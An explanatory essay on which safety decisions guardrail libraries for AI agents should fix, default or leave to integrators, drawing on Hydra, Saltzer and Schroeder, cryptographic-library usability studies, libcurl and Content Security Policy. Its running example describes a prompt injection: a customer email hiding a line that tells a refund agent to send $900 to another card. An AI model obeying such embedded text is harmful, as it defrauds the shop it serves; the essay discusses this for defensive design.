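# Which Safety Decisions a Guardrail Library Should Leave to Its Users

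## What a guardrail library decides, and what it can leave to others

A guardrail library is code that developers add to an AI application to check its inputs, outputs or actions, and to block, change or escalate whatever fails the check. Developers use them because a large language model, a system that produces text in response to text, does not always follow its written instructions, and because a bank, a school and a games company may use the same model but want different limits. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the chip maker NVIDIA both publish guardrail tools for other firms to install.

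The integrator is the developer or organisation that installs the library in a product. The end user is the person who uses the finished product and may have to approve what it does. The library's authors, the integrator or the end user must decide what counts as unsafe, how sure a check must be before it acts, and what happens when it does. Programmers call a rule the policy and the code that enforces it the mechanism. If the policy is "refund no more than $100", the mechanism is the code that compares each refund with that limit. A library author can hardly avoid writing mechanism, but how much policy to write has been disputed since long before language models.

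### One request, from instruction to reply

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists three parts of an agent: a model, the tools it can use, and its instructions. Suppose a support clerk at an online shop works with an AI agent that has two tools, one that reads the shop's mailbox and one that issues refunds. The clerk asks the agent to deal with the email about a broken coffee machine.

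The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the details to use, such as an order number and an amount. The model cannot open a mailbox or move money itself. Ordinary software reads the call, carries out the operation and returns the result to the model as more text. A guardrail library can intervene after the model writes the call and before the software carries it out.

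The first check is on the clerk's instruction, before it reaches the model. The model then outputs a call to read the mailbox, and the software returns the customer's email. This brings a stranger's words into the application. Below the complaint, the customer may have added a line telling the agent to refund $900 to a different card. Engineers call this prompt injection, and it works when the model treats text in a document as an order from the people it works for. A check on the tool's result can look for such lines before the model processes them.

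Next the model proposes a refund of $140. For the shop this is the checkpoint that matters most, since a check here runs before the money moves. It can compare the amount with a limit and the order with the sales records, or hold the call until a person approves it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives human approval as the control to use before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. The payment service's confirmation then comes back as a second result, perhaps with card details that the model has no need for. Last comes the reply to the clerk, where a check might remove a home address or catch a false promise that the money will arrive today. No check on the reply can recall the refund. (If the agent itself writes back to the customer, sending that message is a tool call too, and needs a check before it leaves.)

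Vendors categorize guardrail checks slightly differently. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds: input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output. Retrieval checks filter documents the application fetches for the model, dialog checks steer the conversation, and execution checks run before and after tool calls.

The shop could instead write "never refund more than $100" into the model's instructions. That is easy and will often work, but it relies on the model following the instruction, and a cleverly written email may get the model to ignore it. Code that checks each refund against the limit works whatever text the model produces, provided that every route to the payment service passes through that code.

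### The judgments inside a single check

Besides oversized refunds, the refund check could look for refunds to a card that the customer did not pay with and second refunds on the same order. An author who ships only an amount check has already decided to leave the other harms to someone else. Even the amount check needs a defined scope. A limit of $100 per call lets the $140 through as two refunds of $70, so somebody must decide whether the limit covers a call, an order or a day.

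The threshold comes next. For an amount it is simply the limit. For the email, the check is usually a classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to be, say, a prompt injection, and somebody must choose the score at which it acts. A lower cut-off catches more attacks and also causes more false blocks, meaning legitimate inputs, outputs or actions that the library stops. Suppose that the score is an accurate probability *p*, that a missed fraud costs *M*, and that a false block costs *B* in the clerk's time and the customer's patience. Blocking is then cheaper on average when

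*pM* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*).

With *B* at $5 and *M* at $140, the shop should block at a probability of about 3 per cent. A shop with the same *B* and typical refunds of $10 should wait until 33 per cent. The classifier and the harm are the same in both shops, the right cut-offs differ by a factor of ten, and the library's author knows neither shop's costs. (Real scores are often poor probabilities, which makes the author's guess worse still.)

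When a check finds a match, the library can block, alter or escalate, which means passing the decision to a person. In NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input check may reject the input or change it, for instance by masking sensitive data. Masking makes sense for a card number, but altering a refund would be odd, because cutting $140 to $100 gives the customer a partial refund that nobody agreed to.

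Checks also break. If a fraud-scoring service goes down, a library that fails open lets every refund through unchecked, and one that fails closed blocks every refund until someone repairs the service. The term "fail-safe" can be confusing here. In October 2025 OpenAI documented a "fail-safe" mode in which the application continues after a check crashes, which is failing open. In older security literature, "fail-safe" means nearly the opposite.

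The last decision is who reviews the requests that the library escalates. The clerk is quick and knows the case. But a clerk who approves forty refunds a day may stop reading them, and is the wrong reviewer if the worry is refunds to the clerk's friends. The manager is slower and may know less about the order.

Every checkpoint requires all five judgments. The small agent above has six checkpoints (the instruction, two kinds of tool call, two kinds of result, and the reply), which makes thirty decisions, many of them trivial. Adding a third tool would increase that number.

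### Five ways to handle one judgment

A library author who has written the code for a refund limit still has to decide what to do about the amount. There are five options, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens to the $140 refund when the integrator installs the library without changing any settings.

| Way of handling the limit | What the author ships | The $140 refund on an untouched installation |
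|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A $100 limit that the integrator cannot change | The library stops it |
| Default | A $100 limit that applies unless the integrator changes it | The library stops it |
| Required choice | A setting with no value; the library will not run until the integrator supplies one | The agent never starts |
| Template policy | A ready-written policy for shops, with a $100 limit, that applies only if the integrator adopts it | It goes through |
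| Left open | No limit; the library runs and enforces nothing on this point | It goes through |

A fixed rule and a default work the same way until a user needs to change them. A furniture seller who needs to refund a $2,000 sofa can raise a default refund limit but not a fixed one. A default and a template policy may have the same wording and the same limit, but only the default applies if the user does nothing. A library can also combine these, for example by setting a default limit of $100 that users can raise to at most $1,000.

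A library author who thinks refund limits are none of the library's business can either require the integrator to set one or leave the judgment open. These are separate rows of the table. They look alike to the author, since neither contains a number, but they have nearly opposite effects on the shop. If the choice is required and the integrator hasn't made it, the program halts with an error on the integrator's own machine before any customer has written in. If the judgment is left open, the agent starts and issues refunds with effectively no limit, a policy that nobody chose and quite possibly nobody has noticed.

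Requiring integrators to choose a value can also fail, because someone in a hurry can type 999999 to make the error go away. Researchers have studied whether developers choose well when software forces them to choose, using cryptographic libraries as the test case.

### Hydra and the case for leaving policy out

People still draw on principles from two 1975 publications in this argument. One is *Policy/Mechanism Separation in HYDRA*, by Levin, Cohen and colleagues (1975), who designed Hydra, the kernel of an experimental operating system. A kernel is the innermost part of an operating system, and every other program depends on it. A group at Carnegie Mellon University built Hydra during the 1970s for a machine that joined up to sixteen minicomputers. The designers made it a basic principle that the kernel should consist almost entirely of mechanisms, while ordinary programs outside it supplied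 the policies, such as which job should run next.

The motive was practical. Wulf, Levin and Harbison recalled in *HYDRA/C.mmp* (1981) that the policies of existing systems supposedly worked well "on the average" but often failed in the special cases that mattered to their users. The group took the same view of security rules. Cohen and Jefferson explained in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* that Hydra had no built-in rule on whether a file's creator could withdraw another user's access to it. It had one mechanism that permitted withdrawal and another that prevented it, and users could build their own rules from the two.

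The separation was never complete, and Wulf and colleagues called it a compromise. They had to assume that any user's program might contain bugs or even be malicious, so the kernel still protected programs from one another. It also kept some control over how they shared the machine. According to Levin and colleagues, the policy decisions left in the kernel only settled conflicting requests for physical resources, and only as far as fairness required. Consulting an outside program at every scheduling decision would also have taken too long, so an outside program set each job's priority and time allowance, and a scheduler in the kernel applied them until the next review. Wulf and colleagues called this a parametrized policy. A refund check with an adjustable limit works the same way. The shop sets the limit, but the check's author has already decided to judge refunds by amount rather than,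 say, by the customer's history.

Looking back in 1981, Wulf and colleagues still believed that an efficient separation was possible, but wrote that "we did not achieve it". The interface between the scheduler and the outside programs had become so awkward that a program might receive notice that a job had resumed before receiving notice that it had stopped.

Applied to guardrails, the Hydra principle would have an author supply the checks and settings and let the shop choose the $100 refund limit. But it does not justify leaving every decision to the shop. A bad scheduling program in Hydra slowed only the jobs it controlled. Similarly, a bad refund limit costs only the shop money, whereas a bad rule about customers' home addresses harms the customers, who never chose the library. Hydra's designers kept decisions of this kind, where one party's policy can injure another, in the kernel.

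### Saltzer and Schroeder on defaults and on the people who set them

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on controlling access to stored information, sets out eight design principles, two of which are directly relevant to guardrails.

Fail-safe defaults is the principle that a system should refuse access unless somebody has expressly granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons for it. First, the designers of any large system will give some objects too little thought, and refusing access to those is safer. Second, mistakes are easier to notice. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out people who should get in, and they complain, whereas a bug in one that lists exclusions tends to admit people it should keep out, which may go unnoticed in normal use. In the shop, if the list of permitted refunds is broken, the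 clerk goes to the manager the same morning, but an error in a list of forbidden refunds may not surface until somebody does the quarterly accounts.

Under their principle of psychological acceptability, an interface should be easy enough that users routinely apply the protection correctly, and it should match the users' own picture of what they want to protect. People who must translate that picture into a very different language will make errors. For example, a shop owner who thinks "small refunds go through, big ones come to me" is likely to make mistakes if the configuration file requires a "financial harm sensitivity" between 0 and 1.

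Saltzer and Schroeder also observed that a safeguard a person can deliberately bypass may prevent that person's mistakes but gives little protection against deliberate misuse by that person. An integrator can uninstall a guardrail library, or rewrite it if the code is open, so even a fixed rule can only prevent the integrator's mistakes. The same rule can protect against the sender of a malicious email, who has no access to the code.

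Requiring each shop to set its own refund limit fits Hydra's design, because the shop chooses the number, and it fits the principle of fail-safe defaults, because no money moves until the number exists. But if all thirty decisions are required, an integrator who wants to see the agent run quickly will paste in a stranger's configuration from the web, and the shop will be running on the stranger's policy. A default of $100 is much easier for the integrator and quite safe for most shops, but it puts back into the library the sort of average policy that Hydra's designers wanted to remove. Strict defaults can also make the agent less safe, because somebody will turn the check off if the agent stops every second refund.

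The principle of fail-safe defaults also suits some checkpoints better than others. A shop can list the actions it permits, such as refunds under $100, to the original card, once per order, but nobody can list the permitted sentences. Checks on emails and replies therefore look for bad content and let the rest through. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against this arrangement because its failures can go unnoticed, and a classifier that misses a new kind of injection gives no sign of having missed it. Failing closed does not help, since nothing has crashed. At the refund tool, the library's author can leave the policy blank and still be safe by refusing every call until the shop fills it in. A text check has no equivalent default, because it can't do anything until somebody describes the bad content. If neither the author nor the integrator does, the emails go straight to the model.

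## Cryptographic libraries that reduce the choices developers make

A cryptographic library is code that developers install to encrypt data, sign messages and check who is at the other end of a connection. For decades, library authors have faced the same decision as guardrail authors, which is whether to choose the settings themselves or leave them to each developer. Developers who choose badly get little feedback. Badly encrypted text looks as scrambled as well-encrypted text, and the program decrypts it without an error, so the mistake can go unnoticed in a product for years.

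Such mistakes are common. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, cite an analysis that found at least one of six common errors in nearly 90 per cent of more than 11,000 Android apps that used cryptography. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which a program uses a library.) They also cite a review that traced over 80 per cent of published cryptographic vulnerabilities it examined to errors in the application.

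### Five choices in one encryption call

Suppose the online shop wants to encrypt its customers' addresses. Its developer could use the low-level interface of pyca/cryptography, a Python package, but would first have to choose an algorithm. The interface's manual page, *Symmetric encryption*, lists AES, which is a good default, but also ARC4, which has serious known weaknesses.

AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so the developer also needs a mode, a rule for applying the algorithm to longer texts. The simplest mode, ECB, turns identical blocks of text into identical encrypted blocks, so a thief who can't read the file can still see which parts of it match. Better modes mix in a value, called an initialization vector or a nonce ("number used once"), that should differ for every message. The developer has to generate this value, and in some modes using the same one twice with one key compromises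 every message encrypted with that key.

Some modes also need padding to fill the last block, and the library does not add it. Even then, the addresses are secret but not authenticated, so an attacker who cannot read them can still plant bogus data that the application will decrypt and trust. To prevent that, the developer has to add a message authentication code, a tag that is computed with a secret key and no longer matches if anyone alters the data.

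NaCl (pronounced "salt") is a library that Daniel Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Peter Schwabe designed to remove most of these decisions.

| Choice | Low-level Python interface | NaCl's single call |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The developer names one | Fixed |
| Mode | The developer names one; ECB is available | Fixed |
| Nonce | The developer supplies it | The developer supplies it |
| Padding | The developer adds it where the mode needs it | None in the C++ version; the C version needs zeros in front of the message |
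| Authentication | The developer adds it, unless the mode includes it | Always included |

The zeros are a reminder that "one call" can still leave work for the caller. NaCl's manual has a capitalised warning about them.

### The NaCl designers' argument

*The security impact of a new cryptographic library* (Bernstein, Lange and Schwabe, 2012) describes what Alice must do with a typical library to send Bob a protected message. She takes nine steps, not counting code for memory or errors: she generates an AES key, encrypts the message with it, computes a short fingerprint of the encrypted message, loads her own secret key, signs the fingerprint, loads Bob's public key, uses it to encrypt the AES key and the signature, converts everything into a format for transmission, and joins the pieces. In NaCl she writes `c = crypto_box(m,n,pk,sk)`, where *m* is the message, *n* the nonce, *pk* Bob's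 public key and *sk* her secret key. Schwabe contrasted the "space-shuttle approach" with the "elevator approach" in his slides for a talk, *NaCl* (2013).

Besides keeping code short, Bernstein and colleagues wanted the safe operation to be the easiest one to write. An older library, cryptlib, also advertised a simple high-level interface, but the first example in its manual took six calls. The programmer was supposed to check that each call had succeeded, but the manual left those checks out of the example "for clarity". A developer who copied the example would get code that could fail silently when memory ran out. Its output was also unauthenticated, because cryptlib supported signatures but programmers had to do extra work to add them. Bernstein and colleagues pointed to a long history of programs that skipped this step, treated anything that decrypted as genuine, and were successfully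 attacked as a result.

They also left out unsafe operations. NaCl has no encryption without authentication and, by policy, no algorithm that an attacker could break in substantially fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps. This policy excluded even 2,048-bit RSA, a widely accepted standard. Bernstein, van Gastel and colleagues (2014) write that the library has "exactly one default combination of cryptographic primitives" for each job. `crypto_box` has no argument for changing that default, so it is a fixed rule in the terms used for the refund limit.

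Developers who dislike a library's fixed rule can only stop using the library. NaCl's designers listed services that had weakened or switched off their encryption to save time, and named slowness as the main remaining risk to their own users. So they made NaCl fast. On a $190 processor, it performed more than 80,000 `crypto_box` operations a second, against 9,300 for the fastest option they would accept in OpenSSL, the established library. Slow checks and false blocks can also drive developers away from a guardrail library with fixed rules, and faster code can't always solve this problem.

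The nonce is the exception: NaCl's designers left it to the caller, even though repeating a nonce is dangerous. They considered having the library generate a random one each time, but random nonces don't prevent replay, in which an attacker records a valid message and sends it again. Using message numbers as nonces stops replays but shows an eavesdropper how many messages have been sent. Whether it matters more to stop replays or hide the message count depends on the application, and the protocols already built on NaCl had different needs. Bernstein and colleagues believed that cryptographers should take responsibility for nonces too, but at a higher level, where someone knows what the messages are for.

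A library's author can rule out ECB for everyone because no honest shop benefits from it. The same is true of a refund agent's limit check that misreads the decimal point. The refund limit itself is more like the nonce, because the right value depends on facts that the library's author doesn't have.

### Recipes and hazardous materials

The pyca/cryptography library still offers dangerous choices but keeps them in a separate level. Its upper level contains "recipes" that require few or no decisions. With the recipe called Fernet, a developer generates a key, calls `encrypt`, and gets text that is both encrypted and authenticated. The lower level contains the individual algorithms and modes and is officially called the "hazardous materials" layer, or "hazmat". The library's developers recommend using it only when no recipe will do.

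To use the low-level functions, a programmer must write `cryptography.hazmat` in the code, where a colleague reviewing the program can see it and search for it. The manual also includes a warning that the module is "full of land mines, dragons, and dinosaurs with laser guns".

Hydra's designers separated mechanism from policy so that users could supply the policy. The recipes supply a policy for ordinary cases and leave the bare mechanism available for the rest. Whether this works depends on how many ordinary cases the recipes cover, and an experiment that included the package shows what happens when they don't cover a task.

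### The 2017 experiment

Acar and colleagues compared five Python libraries. Three were promoted as easy to use: cryptography.io (their name for pyca/cryptography), Keyczar, and PyNaCl, which brings NaCl's interface to Python. They also tested two that were not promoted that way: PyCrypto, the most popular general-purpose library at the time, and M2Crypto, which gave access to OpenSSL.

The researchers emailed about 52,000 programmers whose addresses they had taken from GitHub projects. They offered no payment and did not mention security. Of the 1,571 who agreed to take part, 256 went through all the tasks, used their assigned library and completed a valid survey. Most were professional programmers, and three quarters had no background in security. They wrote code in a web browser for an imaginary app whose users collect evidence of abuses such as child labour and human trafficking, in places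 where somebody may seize and hack their devices.

Each participant used one library to complete one of two sets of tasks. In the symmetric set, which used a single key for encrypting and decrypting, participants generated a key, stored it in a password-protected file, and encrypted and decrypted a text. The asymmetric set, which used a public and a private key, included the equivalent tasks and certificate validation, which means checking a signed document that ties a public key to a named server. The researchers assigned participants at random at first. When far more people dropped out of some combinations of library and task set, the researchers weighted the assignment to send more people to those. This kept the groups large enough to compare, but the people who stayed may still have differed from those who left.

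Two reviewers graded every solution, and a third settled their disagreements. A solution that ran and did the job counted as functional. The reviewers then graded only the functional ones for security, and one error was enough to fail. The regression analysis gave these results for the symmetric tasks:

| Library | Odds of secure code, relative to PyCrypto | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
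| M2Crypto | 2.2 | 0.7 to 7.1 |
| PyNaCl | 11.3 | 4.5 to 28.6 |
| cryptography.io | 19.3 | 7.8 to 48.0 |
| Keyczar | 24.5 | 6.3 to 95.4 |

These figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds are successes divided by failures, and an odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. *Write, Read, or Fix?* (Fulton, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) gives the underlying shares for two of the libraries: 15 per cent of the working PyCrypto solutions were secure, and 70 per cent of those written with cryptography.io. The odds of a secure solution are therefore 15 to 85, or 0.18, for PyCrypto and 70 to 30, or 2.33, for cryptography.io. The odds ratio is about 13, although the share of secure solutions is less than five times as large. (The published 19.3 comes from a model that also adjusts for differences between participants.) Acar and colleagues were wrong to describe Keyczar as almost 25 times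 "as likely" to produce a secure solution, since 25 times PyCrypto's 15 per cent would be 375 per cent.

The effect is large, and the errors suggest why. In the task of encrypting and decrypting a text, the reviewers found 17 weak algorithms, 23 weak modes and 29 fixed initialization vectors among the PyCrypto solutions. They found none of these errors in the solutions written with cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, which all made these choices for the developer on this task.

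More skilled developers might not have solved the problem either. Experience with Python made no noticeable difference to security. A background in security seemed to help a little, with an odds ratio of 1.6, but the confidence interval included no effect.

In 78 of 396 tasks, about 20 per cent, participants agreed or strongly agreed that their solution was secure when the reviewers had found it insecure. The researchers found no significant difference in this rate between libraries. Participants made these misjudgments even though they had just read that their users' lives might depend on the code, so a library author can't count on developers to notice and fix a bad setting.

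### Where the choices came from

PyCrypto's problems came partly from bad defaults, although the library is often used as an example of what happens when developers have to choose. It used ECB when a developer didn't specify a mode, and an empty initialization vector when they didn't supply one. The manual contained no warning about either default.

M2Crypto is the better test of required choices. Its users had to choose an algorithm, a mode and an initialization vector, and its manual had no code examples, yet none of them chose a weak algorithm. In the same study, 11 PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete cipher, while generating and storing keys. Acar and colleagues traced the difference to web searches. The first results for encryption with M2Crypto contained snippets that used AES, while those for PyCrypto used DES. Nine of the 11 named the blog posts or forum answers they had used, and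 the researchers found insecure code in them.

When a library requires developers to make a choice, they may simply copy the one in the most popular example. The author of a guardrail library can at least try to make that example a good one by putting a complete, safe configuration next to the error message for a missing refund limit. Copying is not bad in itself, since participants' code had about three times the odds of working on tasks where they pasted code.

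### Counting the solutions that never worked

The odds ratios count only working code, which makes Keyczar look better. Twenty people went through the two symmetric tasks with it and 17 went through the three asymmetric ones, for a total of 91 tasks. Of the 23 working solutions they produced, 18 were secure, which is 78 per cent of the working solutions but 20 per cent of the tasks.

Keyczar left few cryptographic decisions to its users, but its documentation and key generation caused problems. The documentation was an 11-page technical report with a few abbreviated examples, and one participant called it "awful". The library also had no public command for generating a key from within a program.

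Even the 20 per cent figure excludes people who gave up. The researchers had assigned 136 people to the symmetric tasks with each of Keyczar, PyCrypto and cryptography.io, so the raw counts are comparable. The Keyczar group produced 12 secure solutions, and the published percentages imply about 10 for PyCrypto and nearly 50 for cryptography.io. Keyczar therefore did hardly better than PyCrypto, though it had the best odds ratio in the study and PyCrypto had the worst. The comparison is rough, since some people may have left for reasons unrelated to the library. But a developer at work who gives up on Keyczar still has to encrypt the data, and Acar and colleagues feared that such people would turn to PyCrypto.

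Fulton and colleagues repeated part of the experiment between 2022 and 2023 with paid freelancers and students. They used the old versions of PyCrypto and cryptography.io, and 35 people wrote code for the two symmetric tasks. Among working solutions, the odds of being secure were again higher with cryptography.io, by a factor of 4.7 (with a wide interval of 1.4 to 19.4). This time, though, slightly fewer cryptography.io users than PyCrypto users got their code to work. Counting every task, whether or not the code worked, 14 of 34 solutions written with cryptography.io were secure (41 per cent), compared with 13 of 36 written with PyCrypto (36 per cent). In a study this small, that difference could easily be due to chance.

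There is good evidence that fewer choices lead to safer code when the code works. The evidence that they lead to more safe code overall is mixed. It is strong for cryptography.io in 2017, weak for the same library in the replication, and poor for Keyczar. An author who measures a guardrail library only in the products that kept it installed will make the same mistake as someone who reads only the odds ratios.

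### Errors at the edge of the library

Simplified libraries also moved some errors to tasks they didn't cover. When encrypting text with PyNaCl, developers had only one cryptographic choice to make, the nonce, but the library had no function for turning a password into a key. Doing this properly takes a deliberately slow calculation, so that an attacker can't try millions of passwords a second. Of the 29 people who did the symmetric tasks with PyNaCl, 17 improvised an insecure method, often a simple fast hash. Users of cryptography.io had a well-documented function for the job and mostly called it, but 10 of them gave it a fixed value for the salt, an input that should be random. The example in the manual used a random salt but didn't explain why that mattered.

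Results were worse for certificate validation, which requires a program to check the certificate's signature, the server's name, the dates, and whether the issuer was authorized to issue the certificate. Keyczar and PyNaCl had no functions for certificates, so their users had to extract the public key and verify the signature by hand, or skip the task. Across all five libraries, only 22 per cent of participants produced a working solution, and none of the solutions were secure.

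The advantage of cryptography.io over PyCrypto shrank from 19.3 on the symmetric tasks to about 1.5 on the asymmetric ones. Acar and colleagues suggested that this was because participants could do the symmetric tasks mostly with the recipes layer but needed the hazmat layer for the asymmetric ones. Their count of errors supports a narrower explanation. The reviewers found no errors in the asymmetric keys that participants generated with cryptography.io, or in the texts they encrypted with them. Every error was in certificate validation, where about seven cryptography.io users wrote code that worked but was insecure. Only about one PyCrypto user got that task to work, so it hardly affected PyCrypto's score. With 19 people in the group, this can't settle the matter, but it suggests that a missing function reduced the advantage more than the hazmat layer itself did.

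For years, the package had no proper function for verifying certificate chains. In a 2015 mailing-list exchange, *Certificate Chain Verification*, Benn Bollay asked how to verify one, and a contributor answered that for the time being he would have to check the names, signatures and dates by hand. Version 42 added a function in January 2024, after eight months of work by the package's developers and Trail of Bits, the security firm that published *We build X.509 chains so you don’t have to* (2024).

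Encryption of large files has a similar history. In the thread *Recipe for files?* (2014), Stefan Pochmann wanted something like Fernet that did not need the whole file in memory. Paul Kehrer, one of the package's developers, replied that the project preferred to implement an existing standard but knew of none that fitted, so writing one's own was probably the best path for now. He suggested building it on top of Fernet, and another developer warned about attackers who cut off the end of a file. In 2026, version 50 of pyca/cryptography added a recipe for this, *Cobblestone (streaming symmetric encryption)*.

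The developers had good reason to wait in both cases, since a flaw in a rushed recipe would have spread to everyone who used it. But in those years users had to do the difficult work themselves. Guardrail authors will face the same problem with every tool an agent can use. If the library has a careful check for refunds but none for store credit, the shop's developer will write the store-credit check alone, probably late in the project.

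### An option that looked like a switch

Certificate checks also led to a well-known argument over one option in libcurl, the library that the cURL tool and many other programs use to transfer data over the internet. The option, `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST`, controls whether the name in a server's certificate must match the name of the server that the program requested. Without this check, an attacker with a valid certificate for another site can pose as the requested server.

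The option took three values. The default, 2, was the safe one. curl's manual described 1 as "a debug option of some sorts". Many programmers assumed the option was an on-off switch and set it to TRUE, which is 1 in C, so they weakened the check they meant to turn on.

In October 2012 Martin Georgiev and colleagues published *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, a study of certificate errors in software other than browsers. It called cURL's interface "almost perversely bad". Daniel Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, opened a discussion of the paper on the project's mailing list on 24 October. In a reply with the same title, Horowitz (2012) defended the design, arguing that cURL's defaults were secure, so a program needed no extra code to use it securely.

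The default was secure, but programmers who explicitly asked for verification overrode it by accident and ended up with insecure programs. A developer who had never heard of the option was safer. People change settings because they care about them, and a good default doesn't protect anyone who overrides it by accident.

Stenberg proposed banning the value 1. Horowitz objected that programmers who don't read the manual may not check for errors either. Stenberg (2012) answered in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* that 2 was already the default, so it would remain in force if the library rejected 1 and the programmer ignored the error. The project released the change on 20 November, less than four weeks after the discussion began (Stenberg, daniel.haxx.se, 2012). Setting the option to 1 now returned an error and left full checking on.

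The repair removed a choice that hardly anyone wanted, but developers testing against a server with the wrong name could still turn the check off with 0, which nobody is likely to mistake for "on". In guardrail libraries, the danger of misreading a setting is greatest when the settings are graded. If an injection check has levels 0, 1 and 2, some integrators will write `true`, and the library's author should decide beforehand how to handle that value.

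### Go's cipher suites

The programming language Go went further and removed a choice that developers seldom had the information to make correctly. When two computers set up a TLS connection, the kind that protects websites, they have to agree on a cipher suite, a combination of algorithms. Go used to let developers list the suites in order of preference. But AES is fast on processors with special circuits for it and slow on others, so the best order depends on the hardware at both ends, and a developer writing the list does not know which phones will connect.

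Since version 1.17, released in August 2021, Go's standard library has ordered TLS cipher suites by security, speed and hardware support, ignoring the order in the developer's list. Developers can still use the list to choose which suites to allow in TLS 1.2 and earlier, for example to support an old device. The library took over the decision that depends on technical facts it can detect during the connection, and left developers the one that depends on outside requirements.

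### Old systems, regulators and broken algorithms

The plainest objection to removing choices is that the other side's software may require different algorithms. If the shop's supplier has software that expects RSA and AES, the shop can't use `crypto_box` with it, however safe `crypto_box` is. Bernstein and colleagues conceded this, writing that they had "prioritized security over compatibility" and were aiming at applications that existing protocols served badly. In one large success, OpenDNS, which looks up internet addresses for millions of computers, used NaCl in a service that handled billions of queries a day. Their approach works for anyone who controls both ends of the connection or can persuade the other end to change, but it doesn't help the shop.

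The developers of pyca/cryptography have tried to serve users who must use a particular algorithm or key length without steering everybody else towards the same settings. They keep SM4, a Chinese government standard, "for compatibility purposes where required" and recommend it for nothing else. They recommend the version of Cobblestone with 128-bit keys, and supply a second version with 256-bit keys for organisations whose rules require the longer key.

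Old data is harder to handle because users may need to decrypt files that were encrypted with Triple DES long ago. The developers created a module named "decrepit" for such ciphers and announced which versions would remove them from their old locations. Existing programs keep working if their owners change one line to refer to the new module. The developers also let users shorten the authentication tag in GCM mode for applications that need it, but since version 0.5, anyone who wants a tag under 16 bytes has to lower the minimum explicitly. Earlier versions accepted tags as short as four bytes without this step.

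A fixed choice can also go out of date. Cryptographers warned in 1996 that MD5, a standard fingerprinting algorithm, might soon fail. Others broke it in 2004, and in 2008 a team used its weaknesses to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. Bernstein and colleagues expected their chosen algorithms to last until somebody builds a large quantum computer, and promised to extend the library before then. A fixed rule needs that kind of commitment because only the library's author can change the algorithm, so every user depends on the author to notice a problem and act. But if thousands of developers have each chosen MD5 for themselves, every one of them has to notice the problem.

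A guardrail author will need to make such changes more often, because attackers can try a new wording against an injection check in an afternoon. This is a reason to keep the detection method in the library, where one update reaches every shop, even if each shop sets its own refund limit.

### When a coding agent makes the choices

In both experiments, people wrote the code. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, may now install a library and fill in its settings, while a person reviews the result. Removing a dangerous option should help here too, because an agent can't select a cipher that the library does not contain. The effect of examples is harder to predict. An agent may read the whole manual where a person would skim it, but it has also learned from public code, including the old blog posts.

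In the other half of their study, which concerns code review, Fulton and colleagues gave 77 participants finished code for the same two tasks, with security flaws deliberately added. The group that only read the code and commented on it found 75 of 185 flaws, while the group that could run and repair it found 24 of 200. Everyone in the second group began by running the code, and 31 of the 40 moved on as soon as it ran successfully. The tests they had received checked whether the program worked, and the flaws did not make it fail.

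The simpler library's advantage in the writing task disappeared when people reviewed existing code for flaws. Fulton and colleagues suggested that clear interfaces and documentation matter less for that kind of work. If a coding agent sets the shop's refund limit to 999999, a reviewer who sees the program start and the tests pass will quite likely approve it. An upper bound in the library would reject the number with an error, as libcurl came to reject the value 1, without relying on the reviewer.

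## Website and database rules that builders must write themselves

Designers of a cryptographic library can choose one good cipher for everybody, but browser makers can't choose one set of script rules for every website. A shop may need scripts from one payment company, while a newspaper may need them from forty advertisers. Database companies have a similar problem, since only the shop knows who should see a customer's address. In both fields, engineers built mechanisms that enforce rules reliably and left site builders to write the rules. Hydra's designers wanted roughly this division of labour. Researchers have since checked the rules that site builders wrote.

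### A policy for scripts

Suppose the online shop publishes customer reviews, and somebody submits one that contains a script. If the shop's software fails to neutralise the script, every visitor's browser will run it as though the shop had written it. The script can then read what visitors type or place orders in their names. This attack, called cross-site scripting (XSS), is the web's counterpart of prompt injection.

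Content Security Policy, or CSP, is a second line of defence. The shop sends the browser a list of permitted scripts along with each page, and the browser blocks all others. A short policy looks like this:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' cdn.example.org; object-src 'none'
```

The first part permits script files from the shop's own address (`'self'`) and from one other host. The second part blocks plug-ins, which could once run scripts of their own. The policy also blocks inline scripts, which are written in the page itself, so the script in the review does not run.

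Unfortunately, most sites have inline scripts of their own. The developer turns the policy on, the shop's menu stops opening, and a web search turns up a keyword that fixes it:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' cdn.example.org; object-src 'none'
```

The menu now works, but the script in the review also runs, because the browser cannot distinguish the shop's inline scripts from anyone else's. The policy therefore no longer protects the shop against XSS.

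### What 26,011 policies allowed

*CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) analyzed the policies of about 1.68 million hosts, collected from Google's search index. Many hosts shared a policy, and a million of them ran one of five e-commerce applications, so merging duplicates left 26,011 distinct policies. Of these, 22,425 were in force and tried to restrict scripts. The researchers also picked out 2,437 "strict" policies, which did not use `'unsafe-inline'` or allow scripts from every host on the web.

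| Weakness | Policies that restrict scripts | Strict policies |
|---|---|---|
| `'unsafe-inline'` without a nonce | 87.6% | 0% (by definition) |
| No restriction on plug-ins | 9.4% | 14.3% |
| Scripts permitted from any host | 21.5% | 0% (by definition) |
| A permitted host that an attacker can exploit | 79.2% | 41.7% |
| At least one of these | 94.7% | 51.1% |

About 95 per cent of the policies would not have stopped an attacker who had found a place to inject a script. That figure measures weak policies rather than break-ins, and a site with a useless policy is safe as long as its own code has no hole. The researchers were also promoting a replacement, which gave them a reason to find fault. But their automatic tests looked only for well-known weaknesses, so they probably missed some bad policies.

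Nearly nine in ten of these policies included the keyword, even though it has "unsafe" in its name. It was the only quick way to keep a site full of inline scripts working. The developers of pyca/cryptography gave their dangerous functions a similar label, "hazmat", but their users could often use a recipe instead.

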